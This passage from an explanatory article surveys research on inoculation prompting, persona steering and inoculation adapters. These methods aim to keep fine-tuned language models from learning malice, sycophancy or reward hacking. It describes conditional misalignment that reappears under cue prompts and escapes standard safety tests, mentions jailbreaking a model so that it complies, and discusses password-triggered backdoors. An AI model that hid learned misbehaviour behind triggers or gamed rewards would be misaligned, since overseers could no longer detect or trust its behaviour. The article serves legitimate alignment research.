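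According to The Decoder, Anthropic says it already uses inoculation prompting when training Claude, as a backstop in case some reward hacking goes undetected. This is unusual, since most methods named after vaccination have been documented only in research papers. It is unclear from the company's own claim how much difference the method makes in a full training run.

As a backstop, inoculation prompting limits the damage from cheating that the developer has failed to prevent. Anthropic wrote in a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Its pre-release audits had not revealed how severe the models' misalignment was. Whatever role inoculation prompting played in training those models, Anthropic responded in part by renewing its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward bad behavior. If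 those efforts fully succeeded, inoculation prompting would be unnecessary.

### What can go wrong

The first limitation Wichers and colleagues list for their method is that developers must notice a trait before they can write a prompt for it. General prompts help a little. "You are a malicious, evil assistant" worked on three very different datasets, including one about taste in art, where few people would have expected malice to matter. But the same prompt did little against the backdoor. Choosing a prompt by how well it elicits the trait also requires a way to measure the trait, which may not exist for subtle traits.

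The model also has to respond to the request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts asking for bad medical advice or general misalignment often failed to elicit either, possibly because the model refused. The researchers wrote ten alternatives and found that "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor" worked better. If refusal is the cause, good safety training could make inoculation harder, and the developer would need something like a jailbreak to protect the model. The Qwen-2 result suggests that inoculation can still work when the model responds only weakly before training.

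An inoculation prompt may also suppress traits the developer wants to keep. Wichers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini on responses that were both playful and brief, and asked for brevity in the training prompts. The resulting model was almost as playful as one trained normally and learned almost none of the brevity. When they used empathetic and playful responses and asked for playfulness, the model learned neither trait. Playful answers tend to be empathetic as well, so asking for playfulness had also brought out empathy. The method is therefore weakest where good and bad traits naturally occur together, such as friendliness and flattery, and these may be the cases where a developer most wants to separate them.

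Longer training can weaken the protection. Wichers and colleagues saw signs of this in early experiments with the coding and Reddit data, and Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog also mentions it. Wichers and colleagues suspect that training gradually overrides the model's original understanding of the prompt. If so, mixing in ordinary instruction-following data might help.

In supervised fine-tuning, the responses are fixed, so the prompt can't make them worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, so a prompt that permits cheating may lead it to cheat more often, and the grader then rewards the cheating. In a hypothetical example, a model cheats in 1 of 100 answers under an ordinary prompt and in 40 of 100 under an inoculation prompt. The inoculation prompt gives it 40 times as many chances to learn that cheating is rewarded, and it may discover tricks it would never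 have tried otherwise. This does little harm if the model was going to learn to cheat anyway, but if it wasn't, the inoculation prompt could introduce the behavior it was meant to contain.

Wichers and colleagues outline a way around this but leave it for future work. The model would answer the ordinary prompt x, and the developer would add the inoculation instruction only afterward, updating the weights on the modified prompt x′ and that answer. The model would then explore without permission to cheat. Ariana Azarbal and colleagues tested an approach of this kind, which they called recontextualization, at about the same time.

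## Why asking for a bad trait in training keeps a model from adopting it

Recontextualization and inoculation prompting are both based on the assumption that a model learns less of a trait from a training answer when the prompt asks for that trait. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because the request makes the trait easier for the model to predict. Training changes a model mostly where it predicts the data poorly, so the model's default behavior would change less.

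### Less left to learn

After an ordinary prompt, a model might give a malicious response a probability of 0.001. The loss on that response is −ln 0.001, or 6.9. After the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model might give the same response a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.11. Training on the response raises its probability toward 1 in both cases, but the probability starts much closer to 1 with the second prompt.

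A toy model with two adjustable numbers shows where the learning goes. Let the probability of the malicious response be

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + cs)}}$$

b is the model's default tendency, c is the effect of the added prompt, and s is 1 when the prompt is present and 0 when it is absent. At the start, b is −6.9, so the malicious response has a probability p of 0.001 without the prompt. When the prompt is present, each gradient step changes b and c by the same amount, which is proportional to 1 − p, so the first step is about ten times smaller if p starts at 0.9 than if it starts at 0.001. The table shows the result of training until the malicious response has a probability of 0.99 in the training data.

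| Added training prompt | Default tendency b | Prompt effect c | Probability after training, without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.9 → 4.6 | – | 99% |
| Requests malice | −6.9 → −5.7 | 9.1 → 10.3 | 0.3% |
| Unrelated sentence | −6.9 → −1.2 | 0 → 5.8 | 24% |

The request protects the toy model mainly because it leaves little to learn. Half of the remaining learning also goes into c, which has no effect once the prompt is removed. That split is enough for even an unrelated sentence to protect the toy model considerably. But Tan and colleagues' placebo prompt failed to prevent emergent misalignment in real language models, so most of what they learn apparently goes into their default behavior, even when an irrelevant sentence accompanies every example.

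Tan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to emergent misalignment. Insecure code with no explanation looks like the work of a malicious assistant, so training on it makes the model more malicious in general. If the prompt describes the assistant as malicious, it already explains the code. They think Betley and colleagues' educational dataset caused so little misalignment in the original tests because the user wanted the insecure code for a class, which also explains the code, in this case innocently.

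### Following two traits through training

Tan and colleagues tested when the protection begins by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Spanish answers in all capitals and asking it ten questions with one-word answers during training. One question was what the common word for H2O is. Answering "WATER" would show that the model had learned only the capitals, and "Agua" would show that it had learned only the Spanish.

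When the training prompt requested Spanish, the log-probability of answers like "WATER" soon rose close to zero (near certainty), while that of answers like "Agua" leveled off early. The pattern reversed when the training prompt requested capitals. The model therefore seems never to have learned the requested trait as a default, rather than learning it and later losing it. This fits the explanation based on surprise, but the test measured only the result of training, not how surprising the training data were.

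The experiments with Alice and Bob test the role of expectation more directly. "You are Alice" protected a model from speaking German by default only if the model had first learned that Alice speaks German. The prompt was the same in both cases, but its associations differed. The control is imperfect because a model that skipped the first round of training also never learned to speak Spanish as Bob, which is the habit the researchers used to measure the protection.

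The version with capital letters showed that learned associations can make a prompt protective, but not reliably. The model first learned that Alice writes in capitals and Bob speaks Spanish, and was then trained on capitalized Spanish. Training with the prompt "You are Bob" worked about as well as plainly asking for Spanish. "You are Alice" should have left the model speaking Spanish without capitals, but the log-probability of such answers leveled off at around −5, a probability of about 0.7%.

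### Adding the trait to the model's internal values

If a prompt works by supplying the trait in advance, a developer should be able to supply the trait without a prompt. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which adds the trait to the model's activations, the same internal values that Vaccine perturbs.

The developer first needs a direction that represents the trait. The model answers a set of questions twice, once with instructions to be evil, for example, and once as a normal assistant. The software averages the activations over each set of answers and subtracts:

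$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{trait}} - \bar{h}_{\text{neutral}}$$

The result is a "persona vector". During fine-tuning, the software adds it to the output of a layer at every token:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \epsilon v$$

where h is the layer's normal output and ε sets the strength. The vector itself never changes during training, and the developer removes it afterward.

A developer can also suppress a trait directly by subtracting its persona vector while people are using the model. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, note that Chen and Arditi preferred preventative steering, which adds the vector during training, because it preserved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But earlier checks of this advice had measured only the model's abilities. When Tang and colleagues used vectors for sycophancy and hallucination on three models, preventative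 steering also changed how the models refused requests, by an amount that depended on the trait. A developer who uses steering against sycophancy should therefore test the model's refusals again.

### Putting the trait in a removable adapter

A prompt can supply a trait only if the model responds to the prompt. *Inoculation Adapters*, published in June 2026 by Maxime Riché and colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, proposes a three-step method without this limitation. The method uses small LoRA add-ons called adapters.

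1. The developer trains one adapter on data that show only the unwanted trait.
2. The developer attaches this inoculation adapter, keeps it fixed, and trains a new adapter on the flawed data.
3. The developer throws away the inoculation adapter and keeps the new one.

In one experiment, the flawed data were French answers that recommended dangerous extreme sports, and the goal was for the model to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The inoculation adapter learned misalignment from a separate dataset of 5,000 general chat answers that another model had rewritten to be harmful. Unrelated data like this worked about as well as data matched to the task, so a developer could reuse one adapter for several projects.

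The adapter results also support the explanation based on surprise. With the inoculation adapter attached, the loss on the flawed data started lower. An adapter of the same size filled with random numbers gave almost no protection. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait gave some protection, but significantly less than one trained on the right trait.

Three of the nine experimental setups used traits that prompts could not elicit. The most unusual was a cipher that shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight, and so on, so that "oui" becomes "vcr". The model trained on French answers written in this cipher and never saw an ordinary French word in the training data. It was meant to learn to speak French but not to use the cipher. A prompt could not elicit the cipher because the model did not know it yet, and inoculation prompting did not stop the model from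 learning it. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher.

Inoculation prompting also failed in another setup, because the safety-trained model refused the prompt's request for hate speech. The third setup used a base model that followed instructions poorly, and the unwanted trait was sycophancy. Inoculation adapters worked in both of these setups, although they only partly suppressed the sycophancy. Preventative steering worked in two of the three setups.

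Across all nine setups and five model families, the basic adapter suppressed unwanted traits strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than prompting or steering did. Riché and colleagues tried two variants that learn when to weaken the adapter. These kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed less of the unwanted one. The confidence intervals were wide, so it is unclear how much any of the adapters improve on the best older methods.

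The adapters' clearest advantage may be that they leave fewer surprise triggers, meaning prompts that bring out the trait without asking for it. Models trained with inoculation prompting sometimes became misaligned when told that they were *not* malicious. The basic adapter added no such triggers in the three setups that tested for them, while the variants added a few weaker ones. An automated auditor held 20 conversations with each of several models and also found no new triggers for the basic adapter. Riché and colleagues call this weak evidence, since a search can miss triggers, but they have a reason to expect the result: the adapter is gone in ordinary use, so no prompt can bring it back.

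### Prompts and steering at equal strength

Prompts, vectors and adapters all supply the unwanted trait during training, but they may not work in the same way. Satchel Grant and colleagues compared prompts and vectors in *Shifting the Gradient*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 malicious answers. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the assistant recommends gaslighting and isolating the person. GPT-4.1-mini then scored the fine-tuned model's answers for malice from 0 to 100.

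To compare the two methods fairly, Grant and colleagues matched their strength. They rewrote the malicious answers in capital letters and measured how much of this harmless habit the model still learned under each defense. They chose settings at which it learned about half of the habit, picking one of three prompts at random for each example and steering at a strength of 2. At these settings, the malice score was 31.5 with prompts and 37.5 with steering, compared with 91.9 for an undefended model. Stronger settings prevented nearly all of the malice but also most of the capitalization.

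Neutral cues had almost no effect. Random factual sentences left 97% of the malice in place, neutral instructions left 95%, and a random vector left 98%. Prompts about sycophancy left 66% on average, but some protected very well and others hardly at all.

The two methods differed sharply when the model already had the trait. Grant and colleagues first made some models malicious and then trained them on more data of the same kind, with and without a defense. The table gives these results and two measurements of the original model before any fine-tuning. The "push" is the cosine similarity between the persona vector and the direction in which training would move the activations. It is positive if training would make the model more malicious.

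| Measurement | No defense | Prompts | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malice score, starting from the original model | 91.9 | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| Malice score, starting from a moderately malicious model (34.3) | 30.3 | 29.9 | 2.1 |
| Malice score, starting from a very malicious model (91.7) | 91.4 | 90.7 | 30.4 |
| Push toward malice at the start of training | 0.0122 | 0.0023 | −0.0214 |
| Average loss per token at the start of training | 3.70 | 3.36 | 3.97 |

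Steering removed much of the malice the models already had, while the three prompts removed practically none. A single fixed prompt did somewhat better on the moderately malicious model, lowering its score to 25.5 on average. An explanation based on surprise roughly predicts the prompts' weak effect. A malicious model already assigns a high probability to malicious answers, so a prompt that requests malice can do little to make them less surprising. But this explanation can't account for why steering works so well.

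### Why steering does more than reduce surprise

The losses in the table show that the prompts made the malicious data less surprising to the model, as expected. The vector made the data more surprising than they were without any defense, but it still protected the model.

Suppose fitting the training data requires a value of 3 along the persona vector, and the model produces a value of 1. Without steering, training raises the model's own value to 3. If steering adds 2, the total is already 3 and the model's own value doesn't have to change. If steering adds 5, the total is 6, so training lowers the model's own value to −2. When the developer stops steering, the model stays at −2, below its original 1.

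Grant and colleagues found signs of this overshoot. As they increased the steering strength ε, the loss first fell and then rose again. Calculus links the loss to the push:

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\epsilon} = \sum_t \left\langle \nabla_{h_t}\mathcal{L},\, v \right\rangle$$

The rate at which the loss changes as the steering gets stronger equals the sum, over all tokens, of how strongly the gradient at each token's activations lines up with the steering vector. The loss stops falling at the strength where this sum changes sign, and beyond that point training pushes the model away from the trait. In the experiment, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75, and the measured push changed sign between 0.5 and 0.75. The main experiments used a strength of 2, well past that point, and the protection kept improving up to a strength of 9, where the malice score was 2.8.

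The trained models show the same difference when they run without their defenses. The undefended model's activations had moved 5.7 units from the original model's toward malice, the prompted model's had moved 2.2 units toward it, and the steered model's had moved 7.0 units away from it. The difference also appeared in behavior in a separate experiment on optimism. The original model scored 77.7 for optimism. After training on optimistic answers, it scored 88.7 when trained without a defense, 78.5 when trained with prompts and 67.5 when trained with steering.

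Reduced pressure therefore describes prompts fairly well, and probably weak steering too. At the strengths where steering protects best, it reverses the pressure.

### What the explanation leaves out

Grant and colleagues also changed the direction of the push without adding a prompt or a vector. When they forced it to point away from malice at every layer, one pass through the malicious data produced a score of 0.5, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. When they forced it toward malice while training the model on harmless answers, the score was 97.7. So the direction of the push can determine whether a model picks up the trait.

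But removing the push completely made almost no difference. An undefended model still scored 89.6, presumably because it could learn malice through other changes that this vector doesn't capture. A model trained with prompts still scored about 1 with the push removed. The prompts bring the push close to zero, but that can't be what protects the model.

The lower loss is not a complete explanation either. The prompts reduced the average loss by only about 9%, far less than the fall from 6.9 to 0.11 in the worked example. The average covers every token, including ordinary words that a malicious and a helpful assistant would both use. The loss may fall much further on the few words that express malice, but Grant and colleagues leave measuring this to future work.

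The effect of using several prompts is harder to explain. With one fixed prompt, the malice score was 1.7. It rose to 31.6 when the software chose among three prompts for each example, and to 75.7 when it chose among ten. In a similar sycophancy test, every prompt worked well alone, with an average score of 5.6, but a mixture of five gave a score of 79.5. If each prompt makes the trait less surprising, a mixture of them should too. At the start of training, the gradients of the mixtures looked no different from those of single prompts. Grant and colleagues suspect that the prompt has to stay the same from step to step. One reason could be that the model learns to show the trait only when that particular prompt is present, which is a different kind of protection from never learning the trait.

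Another result suggests that making the trait expected doesn't fully explain the protection. When the malicious answers were in capitals, a single prompt that asked only for capitals reduced the malice score to 18% of its undefended level. The effect depends on the training recipe, and with settings like those of Tan and colleagues, the same prompt left 79% of the malice. Random facts and neutral instructions didn't protect against either trait under any recipe, so a prompt apparently has to explain something about the answers, but it can protect against more than it describes.

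The measurements also don't predict which method will work better. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering changed the push much more than a prompt did, but the malice score was 55.8 with steering and 0.9 with the prompt. Steering against hallucination also reversed the push in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, yet the score fell only from 99.3 to 86.0. Riché and colleagues also propose that whatever their models do learn of the trait may build on the inoculation adapter and stop working when the developer removes it. The same could be true of prompts and vectors.

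### The dose and the response

A vaccine contains a weakened threat, but these methods leave the malicious answers in the training data unchanged, and the prompt, vector or adapter adds more of the same trait. The methods instead reduce how much the model learns from the data.

Prompts also produce little that resembles an immune response. In the main malice experiment, they brought the push close to zero without reversing it, and the finished model's activations were slightly closer to malice than before. The prompts protected the model there mostly by preventing a change. In some other tests, such as those on pirate speech and on Llama-3.1-8B, prompts reversed the push, but much less strongly than steering did. An electric bicycle is a better comparison than a vaccine. Someone who rides one up a hill every day gets to the top, but their legs don't get much stronger because the motor supplies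 most of the power.

Strong steering best supports the vaccine comparison. The model receives a dose of the trait, training counteracts it, and the resulting weight changes remain after the dose is removed. The effect is specific, since a random vector of the same size doesn't protect the model. There is also some cross-protection, as with cowpox and smallpox. In Grant and colleagues' tests, a malice vector reduced the sycophancy score from 94.1 to 59.2 in a model trained on flattering answers. A sycophancy vector helped much less against malice, reducing the score from 91.7 to 81.4. The researchers could predict this difference from the gradients before training either model.

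Strong steering resembles hormone treatment more than vaccination, which trains the immune system to recognize a threat. When a patient takes steroid hormones for a long time, the adrenal glands produce less of their own, and if the patient stops suddenly, hormone levels can fall below where they started. The glands have adjusted to an outside supply, much as a steered model adjusts to a vector that supplies too much of the trait.

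A vaccine should also make the next exposure less dangerous. For a language model, that exposure would be more training on malicious data without the defense. During the steered training run, Grant and colleagues repeatedly measured how directly the data would push the model toward malice if they removed the vector. Immunity should have lowered this value, but it rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308. The value measures the direction of the next training step, not its size, and doesn't show how a whole second training run would end. It probably rose because steering leaves the model further from what the malicious data call for, so the model has more to learn from them.

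## Suppressed behavior that returns when prompts resemble the training

In most tests of inoculation prompting, researchers ask the trained model general questions that look nothing like its training data. A model can pass such a test and still behave badly when a question resembles that data. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "conditional misalignment" for broad harmful behavior that appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data or the training prompts. In April 2026 they reported it after each of three treatments that seemed to cure emergent misalignment: mixing good data in with the bad, training on good data afterward, and inoculation prompting.

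The researchers fine-tune a model, ask it the eight questions from the original emergent misalignment study 100 times each, and then ask them again with a cue added. Most of the cues contain no harmful request. A cue is a trigger if misaligned answers appear only in the second round and models without the bad training data behave well in both.

### Diluting the bad data

In one dataset of recipes, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and every other recipe was harmless. After fine-tuning on a mixture with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But when a question about being bored on a road trip was changed to a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. When a question about making quick money specified the maritime industry, 4.3% were. Neither question asks for a recipe, so the model had learned more than a rule about poisoning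 fish dishes.

The effect was larger when the training data mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. But when a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like template, the model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. For GPT-4.1, the rate was 31.2%.

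Diluting the insecure code with 10% ordinary conversation was enough to make GPT-4o look safe on the standard test. With the cue, however, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered its rate of unsafe answers only from 25.0% to 22.3%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to a context, such as a code template. The good examples were ordinary chats, so they probably counteracted the general shift and left the tendencies tied to code mostly unchanged.

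Training on good data afterward worked much better than diluting the data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding cue, 0.41% of answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. That is only about ten answers from three models, each asked eight questions 100 times. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers, so some misalignment remained, but this is much weaker evidence of a hidden problem than the result for diluted data.

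### Innocent requests and opposite instructions

The dataset in which users ask for insecure code for educational purposes had seemed harmless in the original study. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned seven GPT-4.1 models on it, and these almost never gave misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions. When the researchers added a sentence about preparing class materials to the questions, the average rate rose to 7.1%. The sentence had no such effect on models trained on secure code, and GPT-4o models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time. An innocent explanation in the training prompts therefore protects some models better than others.

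For inoculation prompting, the researchers trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Restoring that prompt brought misalignment back, which is unsurprising because it is an instruction to be malicious. But some misalignment also returned with harmless system prompts that a company could easily write for its own chatbot. Instructions to be truthful or direct brought some of it back, and a prompt encouraging blunt, politically incorrect answers brought back more. None of these harmless prompts caused misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code.

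In the experiment with the Hitler persona, the training data contained 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models claimed to be Hitler in 31% of answers when a question requested that format. Inoculation largely stopped this, but when the researchers restored the prompt about adopting an unexpected character, the inoculated models claimed to be Hitler in nearly 100% of answers, far more often than the models trained without inoculation. The rate of misaligned answers rose much less, from 6% to 13%.

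Prompts asking for a different kind of role-play also triggered the persona, as did a prompt *forbidding* unexpected characters and some unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original. The results varied widely, even among models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. One of these prompts never produced the persona in some models and produced it in 90% of answers in others. The researchers excluded one of the ten models because inoculation had failed in it from the start. A second inoculation prompt, about answering as a famous person from the 20th century might, suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. The opposite-instruction result is therefore a possible outcome rather than a typical one.

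### Answers the model would have written anyway

In those experiments, the models learned from answers they had not written. Dubiński and colleagues also tried "on-policy" data, which the model being trained generates. They told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, then fine-tuned it on those answers with the same instruction in place. They fine-tuned a second copy of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers from another model, Qwen3-32B.

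When the researchers restored the instruction, the model trained on its own answers was misaligned 11.6% of the time, and the other model 21.6% of the time. A similar instruction and an opposite one had no effect on the first model. It had little to learn from its training because it already gave those answers under the original instruction. The researchers discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that it would have something to learn. In further tests on two open models, conditional misalignment grew as the training answers became less probable to the model, which fits the explanation based on surprise. Using a model's own answers is not a dependable remedy, since it helped DeepSeek-V3.1 considerably but Qwen3-32B hardly at all.

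Including reasoning in the training data also reduced misalignment. Under its training prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned in 18.4% of answers when it had learned from answers written without reasoning, and in 3.1% when the training data included the other model's reasoning before each answer. Some of that reasoning presumably noted that the user wanted a wrong answer, which would repeat the inoculation in more detail. But the rate was already 6.3% when the researchers used the reasoning model's answers with the reasoning deleted, so most of the improvement came from something else, perhaps the empty markers left where the reasoning had been.

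Anthropic's reinforcement learning had both features, because the model wrote its own answers and reasoned before giving them. This may partly explain why inoculation prompting worked so well there, although Dubiński and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

### When the test prompt differs from the training prompt

Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke argued in February 2026 that part of the measured benefit of inoculation prompting comes merely from the mismatch between training and test prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* summarizes their finding as showing that a fixed training prompt can make both wanted and unwanted traits depend on features of that prompt, an effect Riché and Warncke call conditionalization.

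If a model learns to write in French only when the prompt includes a particular sentence, it will write little French in tests without that sentence. It will also show little of whatever else it learned, so the result will look like successful inoculation to a researcher who measures only the unwanted trait.

Riché and Warncke tried to separate this effect from real inoculation by replacing the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings. Every version still requested the trait, but the model could no longer rely on one fixed sentence. In one test, the training data taught the model to write in French and in capital letters, and the developer wanted only the French. The model learned almost none of either with a single prompt, but with many rewordings it learned to write in French without the capitals.

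That was one of the better cases. In most of the other tests, rewording the prompt brought back some of the unwanted trait along with the wanted one. In models trained on bad medical advice or insecure code, it removed most or all of the protection against emergent misalignment. A developer who uses one prompt may lose a useful trait, but using thousands of prompts to keep that trait may remove the protection.

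The rewording test also can't measure conditionalization exactly, because varying the prompt may weaken real inoculation as well. Grant and colleagues had found that a mixture of ten prompts protected far less than one. Riché and Warncke acknowledge this limit and don't claim that a prompt's meaning is irrelevant. They mostly trained each model only once, and the models were small.

### Can an unrelated sentence protect a model?

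Neither the neutral cues that Grant and colleagues tested nor Tan and colleagues' placebo prompt protected their models, which suggests that a mismatch between prompts is not the main cause. Riché and Warncke did find that irrelevant prompts suppressed traits in most of their tests, but these prompts made the traits carry over more in the test with capitalized Spanish answers.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) also tested a control prompt, which named the topic of the training data, such as sports advice, without mentioning anything harmful. On 17 test prompts, models trained with the control were about as misaligned as models trained with no prompt, which agrees with the placebo result. The paper's account of its main experiment is harder to follow. It reports that the gap between tests with and without the training prompt was comparable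 for the control and for real inoculation, which would mean that the neutral prompt had suppressed something.

The toy model used earlier to illustrate surprise shows how conditionalization and real inoculation can occur together. In that example, s was 1 with the training prompt and 0 without it. Here s can also take values in between, for test prompts that partly resemble the training prompt. With the other numbers unchanged, the model gives these probabilities of a malicious response.

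| Test prompt's resemblance to the training prompt | Training prompt requests malice: before → after training | Training prompt is an unrelated sentence: before → after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0) | 0.1% → 0.3% | 0.1% → 24% |
| Half (s = 0.5) | 9% → 36% | 0.1% → 85% |
| Identical (s = 1) | 90% → 99% | 0.1% → 99% |

The request for malice protects much better than the unrelated sentence when the prompt is absent. It also adds little danger when the prompt returns, because the model would mostly have complied with it before training, though prompts that partly resemble it do become more dangerous. The unrelated sentence was harmless before training but becomes a trigger for the suppressed behavior.

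One person's experiment, posted on a forum in August 2026, found roughly this pattern in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. When the training prompt was a request for malice, restoring it made the model no more misaligned than the same request made the original model. When the training prompt was an irrelevant fact, restoring it raised misaligned answers from 0.4% to 22.6%, and other facts not seen in training had a similar effect. This evidence is weaker than that from the other studies because the experiment covered one model and one dataset and had no formal peer review. Training with the irrelevant fact also suppressed much of the misalignment in ordinary use, which conflicts with the neutral-cue tests. The experiment is most useful for comparing the trained model with the original under the same prompt, because without that comparison, obedience to a malicious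 request can look like hidden misalignment.

Conditionalization occurs, but it can't explain most of the protection in the tests where neutral sentences failed. How much it contributes seems to depend on the data and the training recipe, and researchers can't yet predict it.

### Predicting which prompts bring the behavior back

In the toy model, resemblance is just a number, s. For a real model, researchers have to find out what counts as resemblance, and they can't reliably judge it from the wording of the prompts. Tan and colleagues had already found that telling a model it writes secure code could bring back misalignment after inoculation with the "malicious, evil" prompt.

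*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* instead measures resemblance by comparing the model's hidden states. The researchers inoculated two sizes of Qwen2.5 against malice while training them on five datasets of harmful advice. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time on average with no system prompt, and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored. Many other prompts produced rates between these two.

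For each test prompt t, the software records the model's internal values h at the last token before the answer begins. It compares them with μ, the average of the same values over the inoculated training examples:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \cos\left(h(q,t),\, \mu\right)$$

The questions in Q are separate from those used to measure behavior. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The researchers ranked the prompts by this score and by how much misalignment they produced. They repeated this in a second experiment, where the suppressed trait was writing in capitals.

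| Rank correlation with the returning behavior | Internal similarity | Similarity of the prompts' text |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capitals, 7-billion-parameter model | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capitals, 14-billion-parameter model | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative figures are probably due in part to prompts that told the model not to use capitals. These prompts are worded much like the inoculation prompt but give the opposite instruction.

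The comparison slightly favored internal similarity, because the researchers chose the layer of the model where the correlation was highest and had no such choice for text similarity. The correlation also doesn't establish that similarity causes the behavior. Just before it answers, a model's internal values already reflect much of what it is about to say, so a model about to give a malicious answer may well resemble one in malicious training for that reason alone. Nobody has shown that changing the similarity changes the behavior. Internal similarity could still be useful for screening, since a developer could score thousands of candidate prompts without generating and grading answers to each one.

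### Dormant behavior and latent infection

Vaccine protection can wane over months or years as antibodies and memory cells decline, and a booster can restore it. An inoculated model's protection doesn't fade with time, because its weights don't change between conversations. It fails when a prompt contains a cue that resembles the training, and it returns in the next conversation without one.

A latent infection is a closer comparison. After chickenpox, the virus remains in nerve cells for decades without symptoms and can reappear as shingles. Examining the patient's skin in the meantime would not detect it, just as asking a model ordinary questions does not detect behavior it has learned to show in another context. The comparison is imperfect because the virus usually returns when the immune system weakens, whereas a suitable prompt is enough to bring back the model's behavior. The virus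 is also a separate organism, while the dormant behavior is part of the same weights that produce the model's good answers.

### Safety tests that miss the cue

A standard safety test can easily miss a behavior that depends on an uncommon cue. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 contains the cue and the model misbehaves in 22.3% of those cases, as GPT-4o did with the code-like template. A test with 800 randomly chosen prompts would have about an 84% chance of finding no misaligned answers. The same model would give about 223 misaligned answers in a million conversations.

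A larger random test would help find uncommon cues, but not cues that never occur in the test material. Adding more kinds of tasks helps somewhat. In Anthropic's reinforcement learning study, safety training removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the misalignment remained on tasks where the model acts as an agent. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that even broad tests will find every trigger if the tester doesn't know the training data.

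A developer who uses inoculation prompting has the training data and can repeat the safety tests with the inoculation prompt restored, with paraphrases and negations of it, and with prompts in the format of the training examples. The developer should also run these tests on the original model, to distinguish triggers created by the training from ordinary instruction-following. An outside auditor without access to the training data or prompts can't do this as well, so a clean result on general questions should reassure an auditor less.

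### Giving clean examples their own prompts

*Don't Inoculate Everything*, from September 2026, aims to prevent the problem during training. Plain inoculation never shows the model how to behave when nobody requests the unwanted trait, so the paper's method, stratified inoculation prompting, includes a small number of clean examples. These show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. A typical run has 5,000 training positions and 250 clean examples. Each clean example appears about five times, with varied prompts that don't request the unwanted trait. The other 3,750 positions hold flawed examples with the usual inoculation prompt.

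The researchers tested this on six pairs of traits, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured "leakage", the average strength of the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that did not request it, including negations and prompts that shared words with the inoculation prompt. The baseline was plain inoculation of the same data, with each of the 250 clean examples included once. All scores run from 0 to 100.

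| Unwanted trait | Leakage: plain → stratified | Wanted trait: plain → stratified |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | 50.7 → 25.3 | 93.6 → 95.4 |
| Writing in capitals | 31.1 → 5.2 | 52.9 → 71.2 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 → 14.1 | 67.9 → 81.0 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 → 31.6 | 76.7 → 83.0 |
| Reckless financial advice | 79.1 → 28.6 | 87.9 → 80.1 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 → 29.7 | 82.9 → 90.2 |

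The new method reduced leakage in all six cases and usually preserved more of the wanted trait. Rewording the prompt had rarely done both. The exception was financial advice, where the model used less of the technical vocabulary it was supposed to learn.

Emergent misalignment fell as well, from 28.5% to 12.6% after training on financial advice, from 11.0% to 2.1% after sports advice, and from 29.3% to 10.6% after medical advice. These rates come from the 48 questions fixed in advance, not the eight hand-picked ones. They count only coherent answers, though, and after stratified training on financial advice, little more than a third of the answers were coherent.

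Repeating the clean examples just as often but keeping the inoculation prompt on every example produced smaller gains, so repetition explains only part of the improvement. Flawed examples among the supposedly clean ones increased leakage substantially, while adding an inoculation prompt to clean examples did little harm. Inoculating is therefore the safer choice when a developer is unsure about an example.

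The unwanted trait still returns when a request is worded like the training prompt. With that prompt restored, the model trained on capitals scored 90.6 for capitals. Replacing some of the flawed answers that followed the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakened this effect roughly in proportion to the share replaced. In another version, the researchers tied the trait to a secret password as well as the inoculation prompt. A company could then delete the password from incoming requests, although this means building a backdoor into the model and relying on the deletion to keep it from being used.

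### Training the model to ignore the trigger

Gautam and colleagues instead repair the model after inoculation. They use consistency training, which teaches a model to answer the same way with and without an addition to the prompt, in this case the inoculation prompt.

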